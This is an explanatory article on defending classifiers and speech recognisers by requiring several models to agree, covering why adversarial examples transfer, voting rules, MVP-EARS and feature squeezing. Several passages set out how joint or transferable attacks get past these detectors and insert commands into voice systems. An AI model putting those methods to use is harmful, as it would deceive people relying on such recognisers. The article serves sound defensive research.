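# Requiring agreement among several models as a defence against adversarial examples

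## How attacks transfer between models, and how an agreement check works

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In the textbook case, changing each pixel's brightness by a few steps can make an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, label a cat as a dog. Some training methods make such inputs harder to find, but none has eliminated them.

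One family of defences leaves this weakness in each model, but runs several models, called members, on every input and compares their outputs. If enough members agree, the system gives their shared answer. Otherwise it gives no answer, which counts as a rejection and is written ⊥. A member can also be one processed copy of the input, such as a blurred or rotated version, that goes through the same model as the other copies. The hope is that an alteration made to fool one member will leave the others right, or at least lead them to different wrong answers.

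### What the attacker knows and searches for

Given an input x with correct class y, the attacker looks for an altered input x′ that the model f misclassifies, so that f(x′) ≠ y, while keeping the perturbation size ‖x′ − x‖ within a limit ε. The most common measures of size are L2 and L-infinity. L2 is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. L-infinity is the largest change to any one pixel. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, set an L-infinity limit of 16/255, so no pixel value could move by more than 16 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

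Most attacks find x′ by following a gradient. A model's loss ℓ measures how far its output is from the correct class, and the gradient ∇ℓ gives, for each pixel, which direction of change raises the loss and how fast. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ℓ). Its iterative version, I-FGSM, takes many small steps and brings the image back within the limit after each one.

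A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute this gradient directly. A black-box attacker does not know the parameters, but may be able to query the system or know what training data it used. A common black-box method is to train or download a substitute model, make an adversarial example against it, and submit that example to the real target. This works only to the extent that attacks transfer, meaning that adversarial examples made against one model also fool another.

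In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows that a defence is in place and designs the attack around it. Against a system of several members, the natural adaptive attack is a joint attack, which searches for one input that fools all the members. The simplest version adds up the members' losses and follows the gradient of the sum.

### Why an attack on one model fools another

Attacks transfer between models partly because the models learn from similar data. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, illustrated this with two simple classifiers, both logistic regressions. They were trained on separate sets of handwritten 3s and 7s, with no images in common, and ended up with similar weights. An attack on a linear classifier changes the input in the direction of its weights, so a change that fools one of the two will tend to fool the other.

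Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) generalised the idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Images contain patterns, called non-robust features, that predict the class even in new images but that a tiny alteration can erase or fake. A classifier trained only for accuracy uses these patterns, although people do not see or use them. Because the patterns are in the data, classifiers trained on independent samples of it will probably learn many of the same ones, so an alteration that fakes "dog" patterns for one classifier also fakes them for another.

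There is an odd experiment behind this. Take adversarial examples, relabel each with the wrong class that it was built to produce, and train a fresh model on them. To a human eye every label in the new training set is wrong. If the fresh model nevertheless does well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, then the alterations must have carried real information about the class. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, ran a version in which each altered image steered one network towards one random class and a second network towards another. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, they did this with two networks of identical design and identical starting weights. Fresh models trained with the first set of wrong labels scored 50% and 54% on ordinary test images, and those trained with the second set scored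 59%, where guessing gives 10%. The same image therefore held usable traces of two wrong classes, and the two networks weighed them differently. (The result was not uniform: of the twenty fresh models across all datasets, one scored 10.2%, which is chance.)

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes that transfer depends on how networks store features. A network often represents more features than it has internal dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere, and an attack can exploit the interference. In the paper's synthetic models, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the geometric arrangement of features became more similar across models. Researchers can control that arrangement in toy models but not in large image classifiers, and the paper presents interference as a sufficient but not necessary cause of adversarial vulnerability.

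Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, put the matter in terms of gradients, and their derivation is short enough to follow in full. Let ∇ℓ̂ be the gradient of the substitute model's loss and ∇ℓ that of the target's. For a small alteration δ, the target's loss rises by about δ·∇ℓ. The attacker cannot see ∇ℓ, and under an L2 limit the best step against the substitute has length ε along the substitute's own gradient: δ = ε∇ℓ̂/‖∇ℓ̂‖. Put this into the first expression and the rise in the target's loss becomes

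Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would get ε‖∇ℓ‖. The cosine is thus the fraction of the white-box damage that survives the transfer: at cos θ = 0.3, the black-box attacker gets 30% of it, or needs an alteration a little over three times as large to do the same harm. The formula also shows that a target with large gradients is easier to hit from any substitute. Demontis and colleagues add that substitutes with a stable loss, which tend to be the simpler and more strongly regularised ones, give attacks that carry over better, because the attack does not settle into a quirk of one training run.

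The formula holds only to first order, and measurements on large models don't fit it well. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) computed the cosines between the gradients of five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, and found them all close to zero. Attacks still transferred between these models, whose decision boundaries (the surfaces at which a model's answer changes) did line up. On the image they plotted, moving along the gradient of one network left the correct region of every network sooner than moving in a random direction. Near-zero cosines may conflict with transfer less than they seem to. An image of the size these networks take has about 150,000 colour values, and in so many dimensions two random directions have a typical cosine of roughly 0.003, so a cosine close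 to zero can still be many times what chance would give. Large alterations also fall well outside the range where a first-order formula is reliable.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, likewise attributed transfer to harmful directions that different models share. But they built a task on which attacks did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, so two accurate models can each be vulnerable to attacks that don't fool the other.

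An agreement system needs models that differ in ways that reduce transfer, and a different architecture is not always enough. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), attacks transferred more between detectors that shared a backbone (the main body of the network), pretraining or training data. One attack depended mostly on a shared backbone, another on shared pretraining and data. Two detectors can therefore seem independent under one attack and closely related under another. Different training objectives appear to help more. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), attacks hardly transfer between models trained for different tasks, such as predicting labels, matching two views of the same image, filling in masked patches or removing noise.

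Adversarial training, which mixes adversarial examples into the training data, is the standard way to make a single model more robust, but applying it to each member separately can weaken an agreement check because the inputs that still fool one member become more likely to fool the others. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers. The input regions to which the models were sensitive overlapped very little among the ordinary classifiers but consistently among the adversarially trained ones, even across architectures. A plain gradient attack also transferred between the adversarially trained models about as well as the strongest purpose-built transfer attack.

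### Any wrong answer, or the same wrong answer

Most transfer figures count any error by the second model. For an agreement check, only matching errors should count, because the attacker needs enough members to give the same wrong answer. Suppose an altered image of a cat makes one member answer "dog" and another answer "frog". Both are wrong, so the attack has transferred, but the system rejects the image because the members disagree.

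An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for a specific wrong class chosen in advance. A targeted attack fully transfers only if the second model also gives that class.

Waseda and colleagues counted attacks that cause the same mistake in two models separately from those that cause different mistakes. They altered 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a targeted attack built on the network ResNet-18, then tested the altered images on another network, VGG-16. ResNet-18 got 4,586 of them wrong. On those, VGG-16 was right 3,910 times, made a different mistake 250 times and made the same mistake 426 times. A system that answered only when the two networks agreed would have given a wrong answer on those 426, or 8.5% of the attacked images. The usual count of transfer would also have included the 250 different mistakes.

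They then built the attack on ResNet-18 and a third network together, still without using VGG-16. The altered images fooled ResNet-18 less often (3,012 times), but the same-mistake count almost doubled, to 842. An attack that is weaker against a model it was built on can be better at getting past an agreement check, because it keeps only the alterations that affect several models in the same way.

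An agreement check can detect an attack when the models make different mistakes, and how often they do depends on the models and the attack. In these experiments, most transferred errors were the same mistake in both models, and the rate of same mistakes followed the overall transfer rate almost exactly, with correlations above 0.99. Different mistakes still occurred in every case tested. On one dataset, they made up about 20% of cases for a one-step targeted attack, even between two networks with the same design and starting weights. Larger alterations made same mistakes more common without reducing the rate of different ones.

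### How often attacks transfer

Liu and colleagues provided the first figures for large classifiers. They took 100 ImageNet images that five networks all classified correctly, attacked each network, and tested the altered images on the other four. Untargeted attacks fooled the other networks on 61% to 95% of the images. Targeted attacks made another network output the attacker's chosen class on 0% to 4%. This gap was encouraging for a defender who compares answers, because the models often misclassified the same image but seldom gave the same wrong answer.

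In the same paper, Liu and colleagues narrowed the gap by building targeted attacks on four of the networks together. The fifth network, held out for testing, gave the chosen class on 11% to 46% of the images, depending on which network it was. The alterations were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 30 steps per pixel value, compared with about 23 for the attacks on single networks.

Wang and colleagues measured how well current attacks transfer between models, using 1,000 images and limiting every change to 16 steps. They built most of the attacks on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which is the older kind of image model and slides small filters over the picture. The targets included other convolutional networks, such as VGG-16 and Inception-v3, and vision transformers, such as ViT and Swin. Vision transformers cut the picture into patches and relate each patch to the others.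 The table gives the share of images on which each attack succeeded. For the targeted attack in the last row, success means that the target model assigned the image to the class the attacker chose.

| Attack built on ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, untargeted | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM (adds momentum), untargeted | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
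| MEF (seeks flat regions of the loss), untargeted | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS (randomly transforms and perturbs), untargeted | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |
| L2T (learns which transformations to apply), targeted | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 84.3% |

The basic iterative attack fits its examples closely to the source model, ResNet-50, fooling it on 99.6% of images but fooling ViT on only 7.5%. The OPS attack almost removes this gap between convolutional networks and transformers, so a designer who tested a mixed set of members against the basic attack alone would wrongly conclude that the two types fail separately.

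Because every rate in the table comes from the same 1,000 images, we can also calculate a minimum rate at which the models fail together. OPS failed to fool ResNet-50 on 0.2% of images and the seven other ordinary models in the benchmark on between 1.2% and 9.4% each. These failures add up to 24.8%, so even if no two fell on the same image, all eight models were wrong at once on at least 75.2% of images. That count includes images on which the models gave different wrong answers, which an agreement check would reject. The L2T results avoid this problem because the attack aims at one chosen class. L2T succeeded on every image against ResNet-50 and failed against VGG-16, Inception-v3 and a fourth convolutional network, MobileNet-v2, on 19.5%, 20.6% and 11.4%. All four models therefore gave the attacker's class on at least 48.5% of images, and a check requiring them to agree would have accepted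 it, even though the attacker had worked on only one of them. With ViT, a transformer, as a fifth member, the attack could succeed on at most 41.5% of images, which is still a high limit.

Attacks also transfer well in the other direction. The strongest attack that Wang and colleagues built on ViT fooled the four convolutional networks on 77% to 91% of images. Transfer rates between two models can differ by direction, so testing one direction is little guide to the other. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found pairs in which attacks transferred well in only one direction. For example, attacks built on VGG-16 worked well on Inception-v2, but attacks built on Inception-v2 did not work well on VGG.

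Convolutional networks and transformers rely on different parts of a picture. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) added noise to the areas ResNet-18 relied on most. The accuracy of convolutional networks fell by up to 30%, and that of transformers by less than 10%. They then used this difference to build a stronger attack, which combines gradients from the areas a model relies on with gradients from the areas it neglects. Averaging the predictions of several source models had fooled unseen transformers on 20.3% of images and unseen convolutional networks on 27.6%. The new attack raised those rates to 46.7% and 51.0%. Diversity among the members slows an attacker down, but an attacker who studies how the members differ can use those differences to improve the attack.

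*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* points out that a low transfer rate may reflect a poor match between the source and target models, and the target may still be as fragile as any other model.

### The agreement rules

Let the members be f₁, …, fₘ, and let v(c) be the number of members that assign the input to class c. The agreement rule uses these vote counts to either return a class or reject the input.

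- Unanimity: answer c if v(c) = m, otherwise ⊥.
- Majority: answer c if v(c) > m/2, otherwise ⊥.
- k of m votes: answer c if v(c) ≥ k, otherwise ⊥.

The threshold k is the number of models, out of m, that must agree on a class. Unanimity requires k = m, and majority rule sets k to the smallest whole number above m/2. If k were any lower, two classes could both reach the threshold, and the rule would need a way to break ties.

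An attacker must push k of the m members to the same wrong class to get a wrong answer accepted, and must spoil m − k + 1 votes to force a rejection on an input that all the members would have answered correctly. With five members, a unanimity rule requires five identical errors for a wrong answer and one error for a rejection, while a majority rule requires three errors in either case. A high threshold makes wrong answers harder to produce and rejections easier to force, and it also causes more rejections of unaltered inputs.

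Some systems compare the probabilities for all classes, not just the top answer. A classifier usually produces a probability for every class, and pᵢ is the vector of these probabilities for member i. A distance rule accepts the input only if d(pᵢ, pⱼ) ≤ τ for every pair of members, so a lower threshold τ is stricter. A common choice for d is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries, which ranges from 0 for identical vectors to 2 for vectors with no overlap.

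A distance rule and a vote can give different results. Suppose there are three classes and two members output (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Both favour the first class, but their L1 distance is 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.8. Another pair, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), favours different classes at a distance of only 0.6. With a threshold of τ = 0.7, the distance rule rejects the first pair and accepts the second, so it must also specify which member's answer the system gives. However, it does detect attacks that leave the members on the same class with very different confidence, which a vote misses.

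### What two transfer rates say about three members

Suppose a system has members A, B and C and requires unanimity. An attacker builds adversarial examples against A alone, and all of them fool A. Of these, 30% also fool B and 25% also fool C. Assume for simplicity that members fooled by the same example give the same wrong class. How often does the attack get through?

If B and C failed independently, the share of attacked images that fool both would be 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075, or 7.5%. Out of 1,000 attacked images, 300 would fool B, 250 would fool C and 75 would fool both. Under the same assumption, a fourth member with a similar rate would cut the figure to around 2%, and adding more members could make the risk negligible.

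Multiplying the two rates assumes that the failures are independent, which the rates alone cannot show. The 250 images that fool C might all be among the 300 that fool B, in which case the attack succeeds on 25% of images, or the two sets might not overlap at all, in which case it never succeeds. The measurements are consistent with any overlap in that range. The causes of transfer make a large overlap more likely, because an alteration that imitates a pattern in the data well enough to fool B is more likely than average to fool C. An overlap of 15%, twice the 7.5% expected under independence, needs a correlation of only about 0.38 between the two failures. Measuring the overlap requires counting the images on which all the members fail together, because the separate rates do not include that information.

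Under majority voting, this attack succeeds more often when B and C fail on different images, the reverse of what happens under a unanimity rule. A is already wrong, so the attack needs to fool only one of B and C. Its success rate is 30% plus 25%, minus the share of images that fool both. That gives 30% if the failures overlap completely, 47.5% if they are independent, and 55% if they don't overlap.

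These figures all describe an attacker who targeted only A. A joint attack, which targets all the models together, is not limited to the 7.5% or the 25%. For a given input and wrong class, each model has a set of altered versions of the input, within the limit ε, that it assigns to that class. A transfer rate measures how often a point chosen from A's set also falls in B's. A joint attack searches for a point that lies in all the sets. If such a point exists, the models are jointly vulnerable on that input, even if attacks on A alone rarely find it.

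White-box experiments suggest that it is often easy to find an input that fools several models at once. One attack that Wang and colleagues built against four convolutional networks together fooled each of them on at least 99.4% of images. Waseda and colleagues assigned a separate target class to each of two networks and minimised the sum of the networks' losses. On two of their three datasets, both networks output their target classes more than 90% of the time. If the targets differ, the networks disagree and the system would reject the input, so an attacker who wants the system to give an answer sets both targets to the same class.

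## Comparing several speech recognisers on the same recording

The simplest way to build an agreement check is to compare the outputs of ready-made systems. Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018) did this with speech recognisers, programs that turn recorded speech into text, in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*. Their system, MVP-EARS, guards against attacks that add faint noise to a recording so that a person hears one sentence and the recogniser transcribes another.

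In one example, an attacker altered a recording of someone saying "I wish you wouldn't" so that DeepSpeech v0.1.0, an open-source recogniser from Mozilla, transcribed it as "a sight for sore eyes". Given the same altered recording, the next release, v0.1.1, produced "I wish you live", and the commercial services Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe both produced the original sentence. Most research on audio attacks at the time concerned targeted attacks like this one, because a voice assistant will act on "open the door" but not on a garbled transcript.

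### Independent versions of one program

The MVP in the name stands for multiversion programming, a software engineering method from 1977. Several teams write programs to the same specification without consulting each other. The programs run side by side, and at set checkpoints the system compares their results and applies a rule to settle any disagreement. A bug in one program then shows up as a disagreement. Aircraft makers use the method for flight control software. It also helps against hackers, because an exploit written for one program usually fails on the others. The benefit depends on the teams not making the same mistakes.

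Zeng and colleagues observed that speech recognisers from different companies already fit this description. They all do the same job but differ in design, parameters and training data, and a defender can use them without writing anything new. An adversarial example corresponds to the exploit.

### From transcripts to a decision

The system acts on the transcript from one recogniser, the target, and uses the others, the auxiliaries, only as a check. In the experiments, the target was DeepSpeech v0.1.0, and the auxiliaries were DeepSpeech v0.1.1, Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe.

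All the recognisers transcribe the recording at the same time. The system then converts each transcript into a phonetic code, which represents words by how they sound, so that "their" and "there" do not count as a disagreement. Next it compares the target's code with each auxiliary's code and computes a Jaro-Winkler similarity, a number from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). For two strings a and b, let c be the number of characters that match at roughly the same position, and t half the number of matching characters that are out of order. The Jaro part is

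J = ⅓ · (c/|a| + c/|b| + (c − t)/c),

and Winkler's addition rewards a shared beginning: the final score is J + 0.1·p·(1 − J), where p is the number of identical opening characters, up to four.

Without the phonetic step, "turn on the light" and "turn off the light" score as almost identical, although they have opposite meanings. The strings have 17 and 18 characters, and 16 of them match in the same order, so J = ⅓ · (16/17 + 16/18 + 1) ≈ 0.943. The first four letters are the same, which raises the score to about 0.97. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their method will probably fail when the attacker's command closely resembles what the speaker said. They argue that the method still takes away much of the attacker's freedom, because earlier attacks could hide any command in any recording.

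In the last step, a binary classifier takes the scores, one per auxiliary, and labels the recording clean or adversarial. The main version is a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two groups of points from labelled examples. The boundary is a threshold on one number when there is a single auxiliary and a surface in three dimensions when there are three, so with three the classifier can give more weight to an auxiliary that rarely disagrees with the target on clean speech. Because the boundary is learned, the designer does not have to choose the number of votes k or the distance τ by hand.

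### Detection results

The test set had 4,800 recordings. Half were clean readings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook speech. The other half were attacks that had fooled the target, 1,800 from a white-box method by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner and 600 from a black-box method that could insert only two words. Zeng and colleagues trained the classifier on four fifths of the recordings, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested every recording. Detection accuracy in the table is the share of recordings that the classifier correctly labelled as clean or adversarial, whether or not the transcripts were right.

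| Auxiliary recognisers | Detection accuracy | False rejection rate | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech v0.1.1 | 99.56% | 0.38% | 0.50% |
| Google | 98.92% | 1.71% | 0.46% |
| Amazon | 99.71% | 0.25% | 0.34% |
| DeepSpeech v0.1.1, Google | 99.75% | 0.29% | 0.21% |
| DeepSpeech v0.1.1, Amazon | 99.86% | 0.08% | 0.21% |
| Google, Amazon | 99.82% | 0.08% | 0.29% |
| All three | 99.88% | 0.04% | 0.21% |

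With all three auxiliaries, the classifier misjudged six of 4,800 recordings, rejecting one clean recording and missing five attacks. One false rejection is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true rate could be several times higher. False rejections tended to fall as auxiliaries were added, because the classifier could discount a single low score when the other two were high. Under a unanimity rule, adding a member cannot reduce false rejections.

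Even DeepSpeech v0.1.1, which is nearly identical to the target model, worked well as the only auxiliary, which suggests that the attacks depended on fine details of one release. An auxiliary that transcribes badly is much less useful. With Kaldi, an open-source recogniser that made many mistakes on clean speech, detection accuracy fell below 80%. Audiobook readings are also easy to transcribe. Recognisers would probably disagree more often on speech recorded in a noisy kitchen, which would raise the false rejection rate.

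Zeng and colleagues also tried a plain threshold, which needs no examples of attacks. They chose thresholds of 0.88 for DeepSpeech v0.1.1, 0.82 for Google and 0.85 for Amazon, so that fewer than 5% of clean recordings scored below them. These thresholds caught at least 99.83% of the attacks. A classifier trained on attacks made with one of the two methods caught at least 99.17% of those made with the other. For untargeted attacks, they used 118 recordings with added noise about four times as powerful as the speech, and caught over 90% of them. Ordinary noise is a weak substitute for an attack, though, because it isn't optimised to mislead a recogniser.

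The target recogniser took 8.8 seconds on average to transcribe a recording, and running DeepSpeech v0.1.1 in parallel added 0.065 seconds, or 0.74%. Computing the similarity and classifying took a few millionths of a second. The second recogniser also needs its own computing power, which these figures don't measure. Because Amazon's service was slow, Zeng and colleagues recommended running good recognisers locally.

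### Why audio attacks did not transfer

Every attack in the test set was built against the target recogniser alone, so the 99.88% figure measures how well MVP-EARS detects attacks that don't transfer to other recognisers. In 2018 there was good evidence that audio attacks didn't transfer.

Zeng and colleagues tried to make recordings that fooled more than one speech recogniser. They followed a published two-stage recipe, which first hides a command in a recording to fool Kaldi and then alters the result to fool DeepSpeech. The final recordings fooled DeepSpeech but no longer fooled Kaldi. They then chained two attack methods, each aimed at a different release of DeepSpeech, and none of the results fooled both releases. Finally, they changed a single setting in Kaldi, and attacks made for the original Kaldi stopped working.

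Other papers also reported that attacks often failed to transfer from one recogniser to another. According to *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, most papers on gradient-based attacks did not test transfer, and those that did mostly reported failure. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) cites a finding that targeted attacks on DeepSpeech2 did not transfer even between copies that differed only in their random starting point. However, in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), 5 of 10 commands transferred to other recognisers at a moderate noise level once the attack had been made more robust. That test considered several of each recogniser's best guesses, which favours the attacker more than considering only the first.

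Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for the cause by taking a recogniser apart. DeepSpeech itself was no help, because transfer stayed at 0% whichever component they removed. They turned to a tiny recogniser that only had to tell apart the spoken numbers one to nine, trained five copies of it in the same way, and found that 42% of targeted attacks transferred between copies. Then they changed one thing at a time:

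- Replacing the fixed sound filters at the front (a step known as MFCC) with learned ones raised transfer to 60%.
- Replacing the recurrent network, which carries information forward through time, with a convolutional one raised it to 88%.
- Having the model output one label for the whole recording instead of a sequence of characters raised it to 99%.
- Enlarging the vocabulary lowered it to 19%, and lengthening the sentences lowered it to 4%.

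Some speech recognisers assign a character to each short slice of sound. A targeted attack transfers only if a second recogniser also assigns the attacker's characters across many slices, and a few errors are enough to spoil the sentence. An attack on an image classifier needs only one matching label. If this explanation is right, the length of the output and design choices such as recurrent networks protected these recognisers from transferred attacks, and later recognisers could lose some of that protection.

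### Training on attacks that did not exist yet

Zeng and colleagues expected someone to find transferable attacks eventually and wanted to prepare the classifier for them. They had no recordings of such attacks to train it on, but the classifier takes only similarity scores as input, so they could make up scores instead.

Suppose an attack fools the target and Google but not the other two auxiliaries. The target and Google then both output the attacker's command, so their similarity score should be about as high as on a clean recording. The other two scores should be low, as in an ordinary attack. The researchers simulated such an attack by drawing the Google score at random from the scores of clean recordings and the other two from the scores of real attacks. They made 2,400 simulated attacks for each combination of one or two fooled auxiliaries out of the three.

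A classifier trained only on real attacks caught 99.83% of the invented attacks that fooled one auxiliary. It caught between 30% and 65% of those that fooled two, depending on which two. Training on one kind of invented attack did not always help with another. A classifier trained on invented attacks that fooled Google and Amazon caught only 10% of those that fooled DeepSpeech v0.1.1 and Google. DeepSpeech v0.1.1 was always the auxiliary that disagreed in the training examples, and the classifier seems to have learned to rely on it.

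The solution was to train a classifier on all three ways of fooling two auxiliaries. This classifier caught every real attack and every invented attack that fooled one auxiliary, and it missed 2.08% of the attacks that fooled two. Its false rejection rate was 3.47%, compared with 0.04% for the original. The rate probably rose because the classifier now has to reject a recording when a single auxiliary disagrees, which is close to requiring unanimity.

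The method depends on at least one auxiliary recogniser not being fooled. If an attack fools all four recognisers, all three scores look like those of a clean recording of someone speaking the command. A classifier given only the scores cannot tell the two apart, however it was trained. Zeng and colleagues considered such an attack difficult, if not impossible, for the foreseeable future, partly because commercial recognisers reveal so little about how they work.

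### Attacks that do transfer

Targeted attacks first clearly transferred between recognisers that had been trained in a new way, called self-supervised pretraining. Such a model first learns from large amounts of speech without transcripts, for example by predicting hidden stretches of sound, and then learns to transcribe from a smaller labelled set. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) made 85 targeted attacks on two of these recognisers together and tried them on twelve others. A score of 100% means that the transcript matches the attacker's sentence exactly, and 50% means that the number of word errors is half the number of words in that sentence. The attacks scored 50% to 81% on six recognisers pretrained on the same kind of data as the attacked pair, about 20% on two pretrained on other data, and 6% to 8% on four without self-supervised pretraining.

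Olivier and colleagues trained the same network without pretraining, and attacks hardly transferred to it or from it, so newer architecture alone does not explain the result. They attribute the transfer to pretraining, which they say leads different models to learn overlapping features, much as image classifiers trained on similar data come to share non-robust ones. A defender who chose several of these recognisers because they had different names and makers would still have chosen models with a common weakness. Partial success may also be enough for the attacker, since a check with a threshold of 0.82 to 0.88 tolerates small differences between transcripts.

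Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested MVP-EARS in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, using an attack that hides a spoken command in a song and needs no queries to the target. The attack succeeded for all ten commands on four commercial services, from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI, and on each of 16 open-source recognisers. They then defended the commercial services with versions of MVP-EARS that used two, three and four recognisers, and all ten commands still succeeded against every version.

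That result counts a command as a success if at least one of the recordings made for it worked. Individual recordings worked less often, averaging 65% on the open-source recognisers. An attacker who cannot test recordings in advance may therefore have to play several, and a system that logs its rejections could detect the failures. Even so, the attack defeats the assumption that at least one recogniser will not be fooled, in groups of up to four.

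Fang and colleagues also found that attacks tended to transfer better to more accurate recognisers. This makes it hard for the defender to choose an auxiliary, because the Kaldi result shows that an inaccurate one ruins detection. Commercial services also do not always keep their models secret. OpenAI's service was running Whisper large-v2, which anyone can download.

Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed on how well audio attacks transfer between recognisers. Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, and Deng, Ye and colleagues, in *Time Shuffle*, still describe existing attacks as transferring poorly, though both were proposing better attacks and so had reason to stress the weakness of older ones. Several of the newest results are for untargeted attacks, measured by word error rate, which is the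 number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the length of the correct transcript. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, built attacks on the small version of Whisper that raised the word error rate to 53% on the large version and to about 40% on two recognisers of a different design, to which most older attacks transferred poorly. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), attacks transferred between two recognisers that label sound slice by slice but had no effect on Whisper, which produces its transcript word by word and can use the context to correct a damaged passage.

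Adversarial examples transfer best between a public model and models fine-tuned from it. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) made adversarial recordings using public recognisers and tested them on versions fine-tuned on Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. The average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. Special training reduced it to 27.8%, but an organisation that runs two fine-tuned copies of the same public model should not count them as independent members of an ensemble.

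An untargeted attack of this sort does not by itself get past an agreement check, because transcripts garbled in different ways don't match. The attacker can therefore block a genuine command but cannot insert a false one. The strongest evidence on inserting commands still comes from Olivier and colleagues and from Fang and colleagues, and it shows that the premise of MVP-EARS no longer holds in general. The premise still holds for an attack tuned to one recogniser when the auxiliaries differ from it in design and pretraining, so the check is useful against attackers who do not know about it or do not prepare for it.

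### One recogniser at three precisions

The memory and time needed to run several recognisers at once have also led researchers to use members that are more alike. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, consider running several impractical, so they run a single recogniser three times, storing the numbers in its calculations in a different format each time (one 32-bit and two 16-bit). The formats round differently, which hardly affects clean speech but can break a finely tuned attack. On one recogniser, all 100 attacks made for the 32-bit format produced the attacker's exact sentence in that format, while 72 did so in one 16-bit format and only 17 in the other.

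The detector averages the word error rate between each pair of the three transcripts and rejects a recording whose average is unusually high for clean speech. Pizarro and colleagues report that an attacked recording had a higher average than a clean one with probability 0.91 to 0.98 for two older types of recogniser and 0.75 to 0.86 for Whisper and another transformer, where 0.5 is chance. The check took 0.08 seconds per recording.

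A joint attack then minimised the average loss over the three formats. Every attack produced the exact target sentence, and the detector's score fell to between 0.47 and 0.48, no better than guessing. Relative to the speech, the added noise was only 1 to 2.4 decibels louder than in attacks that ignored the defence.

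## Feature squeezing and the ensemble of specialists

Image researchers ran one model on several versions of an input long before the speech detector that varies its number formats did so. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, ran a classifier on a picture and on simplified copies of it, and rejected the picture if the outputs differed too much. Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, instead trained 21 networks, most of them on only some of the classes. Each defence did well against the attacks its designers tried. Later that year, He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, beat both with attacks that targeted all parts of a defence at once.

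### Simplified copies of one picture

A digital image holds more detail than a classifier needs. A greyscale pixel usually has 256 possible values, yet people can read a handwritten digit in pure black and white. Xu and colleagues reasoned that the unneeded detail gives an attacker more ways to alter the image. Simplifying, or "squeezing", turns many slightly different images into the same one, so it may remove a small alteration. The classifier should still give about the same output for an ordinary image after squeezing.

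Xu and colleagues used two main squeezers. Colour reduction to i bits multiplies each pixel value, which lies between 0 and 1, by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. At 1 bit every pixel becomes black or white, so a pixel that an attacker raises from 0.1 to 0.4 still rounds to 0. This undoes small changes to many pixels, but not a change from 0 to 1. Median smoothing can remove such changes when they appear as isolated bright or dark dots, because it replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, often 2×2. For colour photographs, they added a squeezer that averages similar patches from a wider area.

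Let g(x) be the classifier's vector of class probabilities and sₖ(x) the k-th squeezed copy. The system computes

score(x) = maxₖ ‖g(x) − g(sₖ(x))‖₁

and rejects the image if the score exceeds a threshold. Because of the maximum, a single squeezer that undoes the attack is enough to expose it. For the same reason, the squeezer that does the most damage to a clean image decides whether the system rejects it. (He and colleagues attacked an earlier version, which took the largest distance between any two of the outputs.)

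Comparing the outputs is safer than classifying the squeezed copy alone. An attacker who knows about the 1-bit squeezer can make a picture from pixel values of 0.49 and 0.51. It looks plain grey to a person, but rounding turns it into whatever black-and-white digit the attacker wants. The classifier's outputs on the grey picture and the digit would differ sharply, so comparing them would reveal the attack.

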